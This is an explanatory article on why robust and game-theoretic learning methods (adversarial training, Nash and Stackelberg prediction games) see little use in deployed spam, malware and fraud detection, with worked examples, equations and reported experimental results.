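# Why robust and game-theoretic learning algorithms are rarely used in deployed security systems

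## What are robust and game-theoretic learning algorithms?

Robust and game-theoretic learning algorithms train a machine-learning model on the assumption that somebody will later change its inputs to defeat it. This assumption fits computer security well. Mail providers, antivirus companies and banks use programs trained on past examples to detect spam, malicious software (malware) or fraudulent payments, and spammers and thieves change their material once those programs start to block it. Ordinary learning algorithms assume that future inputs will resemble past ones. Since 2004 researchers have designed algorithms that do not make this assumption, but few deployed security systems appear to use them.

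### A spam filter with three words

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail. It works on features, which are numbers that describe the input. For an email, each feature might be 1 if a particular vocabulary word occurs in it and 0 if not. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present, adds a fixed offset, and flags the message as spam if the total exceeds 0.

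Suppose three words typical of spam have weights 3, 0.5 and 0.5, the offset is −2, and the filter flags messages that score above zero. A message with all three words scores 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 2, so the filter flags it. If the spammer deletes the first word, the score drops to −1 and the message gets through. If each word instead has a weight of 4/3, the full message still scores 2, but deleting any one word only lowers the score to 2/3, and the filter still flags it. The spammer has to delete two words to lower the score to −2/3 and get through.

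The even weights can make the filter flag innocent messages that the first filter let through. An innocent message with the second and third words scored −1 under the first filter but scores 2/3 under the second, so it now goes to the spam folder. This error is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags.

A training algorithm sets a filter's weights. It takes labelled examples and a loss function, which measures how badly a score fits its label, and searches for the weights with the lowest total loss. One common choice, the hinge loss, is max(0, 1 − s) for a spam message with score s. Both filters above score the full message at 2, so both have zero loss on it, and the loss alone does not favour the even weights. Most training objectives also contain a regulariser, a term that penalises some property of the parameters, such as the sum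 of the squared weights. That sum is 9.5 for the first filter and about 5.3 for the second. A regularised algorithm therefore tends to choose the even weights, even though its objective includes no model of the spammer.

Deleting the word is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes a malicious input at the time of use so that a trained model classifies it as harmless. Corrupting the training data beforehand is a separate problem, known as poisoning. How much an evasion attack can achieve depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is able to change. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade and more, bases its whole account of attacks on these three components. The usual extremes of knowledge are the white-box attacker, who has the model and its parameters, and the black-box attacker, who can at most submit inputs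 and see how the model classifies them. The attacker's purpose limits what can be changed, because spam still has to sell something and malware still has to run. The attacker must also make every change in problem space, on the real email or program, while the model receives only the resulting numbers in feature space.

Real attackers may need very little knowledge. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), cites a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 attempts to evade the detector among 4,600 samples it had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

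### Training against the worst permitted change

Robust optimisation builds the attack into the training objective. The designer first fixes an uncertainty set *S*, the set of changes to an input that the method plans for. Training then looks for the parameters *w* that minimise the loss after the most damaging change in that set:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

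Here $x_i$ is a training example, $y_i$ its label, $f_w$ the classifier's score, $\ell$ the loss and $\delta$ the attacker's change. The search for the worst $\delta$ is the inner maximisation. Suppose the set of allowed changes for the three-word filter contains the deletion of any one word. The worst deletion leaves the uneven filter with a score of −1 and a hinge loss of 2, and the even filter with a score of 2/3 and a loss of 1/3. The worst deletion always removes the word with the largest weight, so if the weights must sum to 4, the best defence is to make all three equal, which keeps the largest as small as possible.

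For some models this reasoning removes the inner maximisation. Biggio and Roli describe a result by Xu and colleagues for the linear support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss and a regulariser. Robust training of this model is equivalent to ordinary training with a particular regulariser, which depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. The regulariser penalises the largest single weight if the attacker's total change is limited but can all go into one feature, and the sum of the weights' absolute sizes if the attacker can change every feature a little. In these cases robust training takes hardly more computation than ordinary training.

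Neural networks allow no such shortcut, because their loss has no simple maximum that a formula could supply. Adversarial training is the approximate form of robust optimisation that researchers use for them: it trains the model on attacks generated against it during training. In the version that became standard, from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the algorithm takes a training example and improves an attack on it in small steps:

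$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss *L* of a network with parameters $\theta$ rises fastest. The algorithm moves each feature a distance $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ maps the result to the nearest input that the uncertainty set allows. After several such steps, the algorithm updates the network's parameters on the attacked example instead of the original, then repeats the process with the next batch. The method takes more computation than ordinary training because it must construct an attack before each update.

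The approximation weakens the guarantee, because a network trained this way resists the attacks that the search finds, and a better search might find worse ones. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The losses were nearly all alike, which led them to conjecture that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of small colour photographs.

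Both methods assume an attacker who knows the model, wants to harm it as much as possible, and is limited only by *S*. Neither method accounts for the resources an attacker must spend.

### Giving the attacker costs of its own

A prediction game supplies that notion. The learner picks a classifier, the attacker picks changes to the data, and each has a cost function. The learner's cost $C_L$ is its loss on the changed data plus a regulariser. The attacker's cost $C_A$ is what it loses when the classifier works, plus a penalty for altering the data. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, argue for separate cost functions with the example of a fraudster who exploits stolen account details. The fraudster wants profit, while the mail provider wants to catch spam with almost no false positives. These aims conflict but are not exact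 opposites, so a learner that assumes the attacker only wants to maximise the learner's loss will be too pessimistic.

The three-word filter shows the difference. Suppose a delivered spam is worth 1 to the spammer, and each deleted word reduces that value by 0.6 because it weakens the sales pitch. The spammer can evade the uneven weights by deleting one word, for a net gain of 0.4. Evading the even weights takes two deletions, which reduce the value by 1.2, more than the spam is worth, so the spammer gives up and the filter catches the message. A learner given these payoffs can therefore settle on the even weights. A robust optimiser whose uncertainty set allows two deletions must still catch the message when any single word is left, so it has to flag every message that contains even one of the three words, including innocent mail.

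There are two main versions of the game, and they differ in who moves when. In the Nash version both players choose at the same time. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices $(w^*, D^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing only its own:

$$w^*\in\arg\min_{w} C_L(w,D^*),\qquad D^*\in\arg\min_{D} C_A(w^*,D)$$

In a Stackelberg game one player commits first and the other responds after seeing that choice. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, have the learner go first. If $R(w)$ denotes the changes that are cheapest for the attacker once it has seen the model *w*, the learner solves

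$$\min_{w}\ \max_{D\in R(w)} C_L(w,D)$$

The maximum covers ties: where several responses suit the attacker equally well, the learner prepares for the one that hurts it most.

In the Nash version, the attacker is rational and has no information about the filter when preparing the data. A spammer who can send test messages to his own account does have some information, and Brückner and Scheffer warn that playing the equilibrium may then be a bad choice for the learner. In the Stackelberg version, the attacker knows the complete model, which overstates what a real attacker would know. In both versions, the learner must know the attacker's costs, and a usable equilibrium exists only under further conditions. Biggio and Roli doubt that real attackers have the objectives assumed in these games, and suggest checking the assumed behaviour against observed attacks.

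### From naive Bayes to neural networks

The research began with spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled a contest between a spammer and naive Bayes, then the usual spam classifier. Naive Bayes also adds up one number per word (the logarithm of how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail), so the three-word filter is a simplified version of it. In their main scenario, the spammer gained 20 units for each delivered spam and lost 1 for each added word. They first computed the fewest added words that would get each spam past the filter. They then changed the filter so that, for each incoming message, it worked out which original spams the spammer would have turned into exactly that message and counted the probabilities of those originals as evidence of spam.

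The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With no attack, plain naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages. Once the spammer added words, it missed all 481. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 under the same attack and flagged no legitimate mail, where plain naive Bayes had flagged two messages. The gain was smaller when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. Plain naive Bayes then missed 408 spam messages, and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

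The test favoured the defender because the simulated spammer attacked the old filter, unaware that a new one existed, while the new filter was built with exact information about the spammer's costs and strategy. Dalvi and colleagues also ran a repeated game, in which a fresh naive Bayes model learned from the attacked messages in every round. The game never stabilised, because words that the spammer added in one round became marks of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later the model treated them as innocent again. Later writers remember the paper for this retraining on simulated attacks, which Biggio and Roli treat as a forerunner of adversarial training.

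Other groups spent the following years on heuristics for spreading a linear filter's weights more evenly, and on games in which the attacker deletes features. The Stackelberg and Nash prediction games followed in 2011 and 2012, both tested on email. In 2013 and 2014, two groups independently showed that an attacker can fool neural networks by following the gradient, and much of the field turned to images. Adversarial training in its present form developed from that work on images. NIST still counts it among the most promising defences against evasion, but warns that it lowers accuracy and that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

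### What counts as adoption

A company has adopted one of these methods if it uses the method to train a deployed system that handles real mail, files or payments. Releasing a toolkit for adversarial training or running a pilot does not count. This standard is strict because, according to *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), researchers evaluate many learning-based security systems only in the laboratory, which overstates their practical impact.

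Two common practices come close to robust learning. Many filters learn regularly from newly caught spam, but those examples come from attacks that have already happened, whereas adversarial training generates its own attacks in advance. Xu and colleagues proved that regularised support vector machines are equivalent to robust ones, so any regularised support vector machine is already robust against some kind of small change. It should count as adoption only if its builders chose the regulariser with an attacker in mind, because otherwise the term would be meaningless.

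It is hard to prove that deployed systems don't use these algorithms, because security vendors seldom publish how they train their models. Brückner and colleagues remarked in 2012 that neither email providers nor credit card companies disclose comprehensive documentation of their security measures. A vendor that used adversarial training would have a reason to keep it secret, since attackers could learn from a description of its uncertainty set which changes the model had not been trained on. We would therefore expect few public reports of use if adoption were low, and to some extent also if vendors were using these algorithms secretly.

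Indirect evidence suggests low adoption. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on its authors' experience with large systems, concludes that algorithmic defences have not substantially improved security in practice, because real deployments often violate the defences' assumptions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) cites a sample of 28 companies in 11 industries, of which only six were ready to dedicate staff to building robust models. The sample is small, and it measures readiness rather than use. Still, few of the other 22 companies were probably using robust models, since they were not ready to dedicate staff to building them.

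## What must be true for a game-theoretic method to work?

Prediction games require more assumptions than robust optimisation because they model what the attacker wants as well as what it can change. The Nash prediction game is the easiest to examine, since Brückner and colleagues stated every condition it depends on and tested several of them on real email.

### The two cost functions

The learner is a mail provider that chooses the weights $w$ of a linear filter. Its opponent is a single player standing for everyone who sends mail, honest senders included. Each of the $n$ training emails has a feature vector $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The senders may turn $x_i$ into $x'_i$, and $D$ is the full set of changed emails. In the version that Brückner and colleagues call Nash logistic regression, the two players' costs are

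$$C_L(w,D)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i w^\top x'_i}\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$C_A(w,D)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\log\!\big(1+e^{\,w^\top x'_i}\big)+\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x'_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

The learner's sum is large when spam scores low or legitimate mail scores high, and its second term is the usual penalty on large weights. The senders' sum rises with the score of every email, spam or not, because an honest sender also loses when the filter blocks a message. Their second term is a penalty on editing that grows with the squared distance between the old email and the new one, and $\rho_A$ sets its strength. The factors $a_i$ and $b_i$ let the designer weight each email differently for each player, so a lost business letter can count heavily against the provider without being worth anything to a spammer.

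The spammer's penalty for editing a message is a distance in feature space that weights all words equally, so deleting the name of the product is penalized no more than deleting "hello".

### What the players must know and do

According to Brückner and colleagues, playing the Nash equilibrium is rational only if both players move at the same time, each knows both cost functions and every move open to the other, each minimises its own cost, and the game has exactly one such equilibrium.

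The first condition, that both sides move simultaneously, fails when a spammer sends himself test messages to see what the filter blocks. It also fails when a provider retrains its filter on yesterday's spam, because the provider then moves after the spammer. Brückner and colleagues would treat retraining as the same game repeated, with simultaneous moves in each round.

Full knowledge includes a complete list of the attacker's possible moves, but spammers have repeatedly added new ones. Biggio and Roli recount that spammers began putting their text inside attached images in 2005 and sent large amounts of this image spam in 2006 and 2007. Providers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in images, and spammers then added noise to the images. A game in which the attacker can only add or delete words includes none of these moves, so its equilibrium offers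 no protection against them.

Each player must minimise its own cost, because an equilibrium guarantees nothing against an attacker who doesn't play the equilibrium strategy. Brückner and Scheffer warn that both players may then do arbitrarily badly. Robust optimisation is safer in this respect because the worst-case loss it computes on the training data is an upper limit for every attacker who stays inside the uncertainty set, including one who is confused or has misjudged his own costs.

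Having several equilibria can lead to a similar failure. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if they follow different rules. Similarly, if the learner prepares for one equilibrium while the attacker plays another, both players' losses can be arbitrarily high. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain, because any equilibrium strategy works equally well against all of the opponent's equilibrium strategies. The problem comes from giving the players separate aims, which was the reason for using a prediction game.

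### What the mathematics requires

A game may also have no equilibrium. Suppose a spammer must advertise with either "cheap" or "free", and the filter can penalise only one of the two words. The spammer will switch to the word that isn't penalised, and the filter should then switch to penalising that word, so no pair of choices is stable. If the filter can divide its weight between the words and the spammer can include each word to any degree, the game has an equilibrium in which both sides split evenly between the two words.

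Brückner and colleagues require each player's set of choices to be convex, which means that any blend of two allowed choices is also allowed. Real emails don't meet this requirement because a word is either present or absent, but the researchers let the changed emails take fractional values anyway. They expect the resulting filter to be more defensive than it needs to be, though less so than a worst-case filter. The sets must also be compact (closed and bounded), because otherwise a player might always do better by going a little further and never have a best choice. This requirement is mild because the limits on the weights and the edits can be arbitrarily large.

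The losses must be convex as well. Without convexity, a small change in one player's move can cause a large jump in the other's best reply, and there may be no equilibrium, which is a pair of moves that are best replies to each other. At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are convex, each player's set of possible moves is convex and compact, and the regularisers are suitable.

Proving that there is only one takes more, beginning with losses that have continuous second derivatives. The hinge loss has a corner where it reaches zero, so the ordinary support vector machine (SVM) does not qualify. Brückner and colleagues replaced its loss with a smooth one. Writing $m$ for the score multiplied by the label and $h$ for the width of the smoothed part, it is

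$$\ell(m)=\begin{cases}-m & m<-h\\[2pt] \dfrac{h-m}{2}-\dfrac{h}{\pi}\cos\!\Big(\dfrac{\pi m}{2h}\Big) & |m|\le h\\[2pt] 0 & m>h\end{cases}$$

They call the game with this loss the Nash support vector machine.

The uniqueness argument is short in outline. Let $u$ stand for a pair of choices $(w,D)$, and let $g(u)$ be the vector that stacks the slope of each player's cost with respect to its own choice, suitably weighted. If $u$ is an equilibrium, neither player gains by moving towards any other allowed pair $v$, so $g(u)^\top(v-u)\ge 0$. If $v$ is an equilibrium too, then $g(v)^\top(u-v)\ge 0$. Adding the two lines gives

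$$\big(g(u)-g(v)\big)^\top(u-v)\le 0$$

There can therefore be at most one equilibrium if this product is positive for every pair of distinct points. It is positive whenever $J$, the matrix of derivatives of $g$, is positive definite, meaning that $z^\top J z>0$ for every nonzero $z$.

Three further requirements make the matrix positive definite. One is that the two players' losses have equal second derivatives, which Brückner and colleagues call a crucial restriction. The logistic losses above meet it because the senders' loss mirrors the learner's loss on spam. But there is no reason to expect a spammer's losses to have the same curvature as the provider's.

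The penalty for editing one email must also not depend on the edits to the others, unless both players weight the emails identically. Spammers usually edit a template that a network of hijacked computers turns into many messages. A realistic penalty would link the edits to those messages, so the designer would have to use the same weights for both players.

The last requirement is a lower bound on the product of the two regularisation parameters:

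$$\rho_L\,\rho_A>\frac{\tau^2}{\lambda_L\lambda_A}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i$$

Here $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_A$ are the smallest curvatures of the two regularisers, and $\tau$ is the largest possible size of the average of the two losses' slopes. For Nash logistic regression with equal weights of $1/n$, it is enough that $\rho_L\rho_A\ge 1$. If the attacker's edits are penalised heavily ($\rho_A=8$), the learner can regularise lightly, with $\rho_L=0.125$. If they are penalised lightly ($\rho_A=0.1$), this condition requires $\rho_L$ to be at least 10. Strong regularisation damps each player's reaction to the other, so the reactions cannot amplify each other and lead to more than one equilibrium.

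This proof replaced one that was wrong. In 2009 Brückner and Scheffer, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had already published conditions for a unique equilibrium. Their argument split the matrix into two parts, showed that the eigenvalues of each part have positive real parts, and inferred that the whole is positive definite. A small example shows why this fails:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\10&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&10\\10&2\end{pmatrix}$$

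Both matrices on the left have only the eigenvalue 1, yet their sum has the eigenvalue −8. The first matrix alone is not positive definite, since $z=(1,-1)$ gives $z^\top Jz=-8$. The mathematician Christian Kanzow found the flaw in 2010, according to the 2011 preprint by Brückner, Kanzow and colleagues that gives the corrected theorem.

### How the conditions held up on real email

The experiments used four collections of email, each in order of arrival. The largest held 169,612 messages that an email company gathered between 2007 and 2010. The others came from public mailing lists, the researchers' own mail, and a 2007 benchmark collection that covers only three months.

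The first experiment tested the bound on the regularisation parameters. Brückner and colleagues drew 400 emails from the company's mail and ran two solvers from random starting points, ten times for each setting. When the parameters met the bound, both solvers always reached the same equilibrium. They still did so when their product was too small by a factor of up to 4. At larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved towards different equilibria. The size of these violations is unclear because the journal article gives factors of 8 and 16 in its text but 16 and 64 in its figure legend. The bound is therefore stricter than necessary, but a designer still has to avoid large violations.

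The assumption of full knowledge fared worse. The learner has to know the attacker's parameter, $\rho_A$, so the researchers tried to estimate it. They trained on a sample of the oldest 2,000 emails and tuned both players' parameters on a held-out sample of the next 2,000, reasoning that spammers would already have adapted somewhat between the two. This worked for the learner's parameter, but $\rho_A$ had almost no effect on accuracy in the held-out emails, so they could not determine it, even though the choice of parameters mattered much more on later mail. They fixed $\rho_A$ at 8 for Nash logistic regression and at 2 for the Nash SVM because these values generally did well on the held-out emails.

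A wrong guess for $\rho_A$ changes the attack that the filter is trained to resist. In Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg version, the spammer is predicted to add or delete about 32 words per spam message when $\rho_A$ is 4, and fewer than 2 when it is 1,024.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who does play the equilibrium, to find out what the Nash filter gains and loses. They scored the filters by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter flags). The learner and the attacker each worked from their own sample of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, and the results are averages over 100 repetitions.

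| Email collection | Ordinary logistic regression, no attack | Nash version, no attack | Ordinary logistic regression, attack | Nash version, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email company | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Researchers' mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| 2007 benchmark | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the company's mail, the Nash filter scores 0.033 lower than the ordinary filter when nobody attacks and 0.013 higher when somebody does. It therefore does better on average only if the attack is present more than about 72% of the time. On the mailing-list emails, the threshold is 14%. The SVM results follow the same pattern with smaller differences. On the company's mail, the ordinary SVM scored 0.955 without an attack and 0.928 with one, while the Nash version scored 0.939 in both cases.

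These figures show how the filter performs when its assumptions about the attacker are correct. The researchers acknowledged that real spammers might not play a Nash equilibrium, so their last main experiment used no simulated attacker. They trained each method on small samples of old mail and tested it on all later mail, divided into 20 consecutive blocks per collection, which gives 80 comparisons between any two methods.

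Nash logistic regression did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 of the comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The Nash SVM beat the ordinary SVM in 65 and lost in 2. Its smoother loss function cannot explain this, because the ordinary SVM beat an SVM with the same loss function but no game 53 times and never lost to it. A worst-case method, designed to withstand the deletion of any 25 words from each spam message, beat the ordinary SVM 20 times and lost to it 30 times. Each Nash model beat the worst-case method 57 times. On this evidence, a worst-case attacker is too pessimistic a model of a spammer.

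This is the strongest result in favour of prediction games, but a provider would need more evidence before relying on it. Each model learned from only 400 emails. When the researchers varied the number from 50 to 3,200 on the company's mail, the advantage shrank as the number grew, and the Nash models took up to 150 times as long to train. None of the filters was retrained, although some of the test mail arrived years after the training mail. A deployed filter that regularly learns from new spam would have adapted in that time. The F-measure also gives no special weight to false positives, although a mail provider can tolerate almost none.

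### When the attacker sees the filter

The Stackelberg version does not require simultaneous moves or a unique equilibrium, the conditions that spammers break most easily, because the attacker sees the learner's weights before responding. It still requires the attacker to minimise its loss function and the learner to know what that function is.

The learner works backwards from the attacker's reply. If the attacker's loss is convex and smooth and its price of editing is the squared distance, Brückner and Scheffer show that it has exactly one best reply in feature space, which has the form

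$$x'_i=x_i-t_i\,w$$

The attacker shifts each email's features in the direction opposite to the filter's weight vector, by an amount $t_i$ that depends on how hard the email is to edit. The learner can substitute this formula for the attacker's response into its own objective function and solve a single optimisation problem.

The simplest case is an attacker whose loss rises in proportion to the score. If all emails are weighted equally, $t_i=1/\rho_A$ and every score falls by $\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_A$. In the three-word example, the sum of squared weights is 9.5 for the uneven filter and about 5.3 for the even one. With $\rho_A=4$, the full spam message's score drops from 2 to about −0.4 under the uneven weights, so the message gets through, but only to about 0.7 under the even weights, so the filter still flags it.

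The learner can calculate in advance how much edits will lower the score of spam, so it only has to require a correspondingly higher score for spam during training. Brückner and Scheffer prove that, with the hinge loss, this game is equivalent to an existing method, the SVM with uneven margins. As spam becomes harder to edit, the drop in score goes to zero and the method becomes the ordinary SVM.

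Other loss functions don't give such a simple form. The optimisation problem is then generally not convex, so standard solvers find only a local optimum. The learner no longer needs the uniqueness condition, but its solution may not be the true equilibrium.

Brückner and Scheffer ran the same kind of chronological test on the same four collections. A Stackelberg filter with a logistic loss for the attacker beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost 5 times. Against Nash logistic regression, it was nearly even, with 16 wins and 14 losses. But a Stackelberg filter built on the assumption that the attacker's aims were exactly opposite to the learner's lost to the Nash version 57 times and won only twice. At least for spam, the assumption about the attacker's aims seems to matter much more than whether the attacker moves second.

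### Games with an uncertain or partly hidden attacker

If the learner cannot know the attacker's costs, it can try to allow for its ignorance. Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, give the learner a prior, a probability distribution $p$ over the unknown parameters $\theta$ of the attacker's objective. Their setting is regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. In a Bayesian equilibrium, the learner minimises its average cost over all the attackers it considers possible, and each possible attacker plays its own best reply:

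$$w^*\in\arg\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\big[C_L(w,D^*_\theta)\big],\qquad D^*_\theta\in\arg\min_D C_A(w^*,D;\theta)$$

A provider that cannot tell whether $\rho_A$ is 2 or 32 could give each value a probability of one half. This prior would keep the learner from relying entirely on a single wrong guess. However, Großhans and colleagues state conditions for a unique equilibrium of the game with a prior too, so the earlier mathematical concerns apply here in a different form. The provider also needs a basis for choosing the prior. The held-out emails could hardly distinguish one value of $\rho_A$ from another, and they would be no better for estimating how likely each value is. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) returned to the same game eight years later, and its learner still depends on a prior.

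Randomised games, in which each player chooses probabilities for its moves instead of a single move, loosen a different condition. In the example of "cheap" and "free", the filter could penalise each word at random half the time, and the game would have an equilibrium without half-words. Biggio and Roli describe randomised players as a way to simulate less pessimistic scenarios than games in which each side knows everything about the other. The learner still needs to know the attacker's costs, though, because the right probabilities depend on them.

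Researchers at the antivirus company Avast and the Czech Technical University combined random choices with a limit on false positives. Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, study an intruder who smuggles data out of a company's network. The detector $c$ inspects an event $f$ with probability $c(f)$. An attacker who takes action $f_a$ without being caught earns a reward $R(f_a)$, such as the amount of data stolen. The defender wants to minimise the most that the attacker can expect to earn, while flagging no more than a share $\phi$ of innocent events:

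$$\min_c\ \max_{f_a}\ \big(1-\rho_c(f_a)\big)R(f_a)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\,[c(f)]\le\phi$$

Here $\rho_c(f_a)$ is the chance that the detector catches the action, and $P$ is the distribution of innocent behaviour. If the defender can see the attacker's action exactly, the solution is to inspect an action worth $R$ with probability $1-V/R$ and ignore any action worth less than $V$, which holds the attacker's expected reward down to $V$. For $V=20$ megabytes an hour, the detector inspects transfers of 100 megabytes 80% of the time and transfers of 40 megabytes half the time. The defender then lowers $V$ until the false positives reach the limit.

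Usually the defender cannot see the attacker's action exactly. If an intruder uploads files through the same Dropbox account as an employee, the detector sees only the total. Petrova and colleagues say earlier games left this out or had other restrictions that made them hard to apply. For this harder case, they train a neural network as the detector. They tested it on real queries to the domain name system, the internet's address book, which intruders can misuse to carry data out. Even with only three features per event, an attacker who knew the detector could smuggle 50% more data past the best conventional detector than past theirs.

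The attacker's reward in this game is easier to justify than a spammer's cost function, because someone stealing data plausibly wants to steal as much as possible. But the defender must still know that reward, and the test measured success against an attacker who pursued it perfectly.

All these games have one learner and one attacker. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* points out that even earlier work on manipulated regression models assumed a single learner, and it considers a game among several learners instead. This fits spam better, since a spammer who sends one template to the customers of many providers has to get past many filters. Each provider's best filter then depends on what the other providers do.

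### Do real attackers have these objectives?

Biggio and Roli argue that adversarial learning is not a board game with well-defined rules, so their doubt about attackers' objectives applies to every version of the game. Someone who steals passwords may need only one careless reader, while someone who sells pills needs thousands of messages delivered. The Nash game combines both of them and every honest sender into a single player who trades a smooth loss against a squared distance. The phishing attackers in the study that NIST cites do not appear to have been minimising such a precisely defined objective.

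The chronological test is the best available reply. Real spammers, whatever their objectives, wrote the spam in that test, and the Nash models still classified the mail better than ordinary models did. The predicted attacks also look plausible in one respect. In the equilibrium for the company's mail under Nash logistic regression, fewer than 2 words change in each legitimate message and about 54 in each spam message, even though the cost function gives honest senders the same reason to edit as spammers. Most honest senders do not rewrite their mail to get past a filter.

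However, better accuracy does not establish that the game describes spammers correctly. The Nash models may have done well because they regularise in a way that suits small training samples and changing mail. Several results fit this explanation. The advantage shrank with more training data, the models did well even though nobody could estimate the attacker's main parameter, and the simplest Stackelberg game turned out to be an SVM with a wider target margin for spam. The models had almost no advantage on the three-month benchmark, which fits both explanations, since spam changes little in three months whether or not anyone is trying to evade a filter.

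If the benefit comes mainly from regularisation, a company deciding what to build could get much of it from a well-chosen regulariser, without modelling the attacker. Biggio and Roli describe research that approximates computationally demanding game-theoretic methods by changing the regulariser of an ordinary method.

They also suggest settling the question by checking whether real attackers behave as the game predicts and correcting the model where they do not. Brückner and colleagues counted the words their predicted spammer would add and delete, but did not compare those edits with the ones spammers made over the following years.

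## How much computing does it take to solve a learning game?

Training a linear filter ordinarily means finding one weight per feature. Training it with a prediction game also means computing how the attacker would change every training example, which made the original algorithms impractical for a large mail provider's full data. Researchers have since found much faster methods, but only for simplified games.

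### The size of the attacker's move

The emails that Brückner and colleagues obtained from an email company contained 541,713 different words, not counting those that occurred only once. Each email is represented by one value per word. The original emails take little memory, because most of their values are zero and a computer need not store the zeros. But the attacker in the game may change any word's value by a fraction, so all 541,713 values in a changed email can be nonzero. For 400 training emails, that is up to about 217 million values.

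The researchers made the problem smaller by changing coordinates. They described each email by 400 numbers, computed from the words it shares with each of the 400 training emails. The learner then chose 400 weights, and the attacker chose 400 × 400 = 160,000 values.

With these coordinates, the size of the problem grows with the square of the number of emails and no longer depends on the vocabulary. Training on all 169,612 of the company's emails in the same way would have required about 29 billion values for the attacker's move, or about 230 gigabytes at 8 bytes each, but only 169,612 weights for the learner. A provider can avoid this by training on a sample. The largest sample in the study was 3,200 emails, for which the attacker's move takes about 82 megabytes. At that size, running time is a bigger problem than memory.

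### Two solvers for the Nash game

Brückner and colleagues found the equilibrium with two different algorithms. One of them, a line search, measures how far a pair of choices $(w,D)$ is from equilibrium by adding up what each player could save by switching to its best reply while the other stays put. If both players weight the emails equally, the total is

$$V(w,D)=\Big[C_L(w,D)-\min_{w'}C_L(w',D)\Big]+\Big[C_A(w,D)-\min_{D'}C_A(w,D')\Big]$$

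This total is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so the algorithm tries to reduce it to zero. It repeats three steps:

1. Solve both players' optimisation problems to find their best replies to the current pair.
2. Try moving all the way to those best replies, then a fifth of the way, then a twenty-fifth, until $V$ falls by enough. Each trial means solving both optimisation problems again, because $V$ contains two minimisations.
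3. Move to the new pair, and stop if it is almost the same as the old one.

The line search usually needed only a couple of iterations, but each one contained several nested problems, so training could take 150 times as long as for an ordinary filter. At that rate, a ten-minute training run would take 25 hours, too long for a provider that retrains its filter every day.

The other algorithm, extragradient descent, solves no optimisation problem within its iterations except a simple projection, and it uses only the slopes of the two cost functions. Simply following the slopes can fail in a game because each player's step changes the other player's slope. Suppose the learner chooses a number $w$ to minimise $wd$, while the attacker chooses $d$ to minimise $-wd$. The equilibrium is $(w, d) = (0, 0)$. At (1, 0), the learner's slope is 0 and the attacker's is −1, so a full step against the slopes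 leads to (1, 1), which is farther from the equilibrium.

Extragradient descent computes the slopes at (1, 1), which are 1 and −1, then goes back to (1, 0) and steps against those slopes. The algorithm's rule for step length gives 0.5 here, so it arrives at (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to the equilibrium than (1, 0). If a step leaves the set of allowed choices, the algorithm moves to the nearest allowed point.

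Each iteration took little computation, but the algorithm often needed several thousand. Brückner and colleagues could not establish which of the two algorithms was faster overall, and both were much slower than ordinary training.

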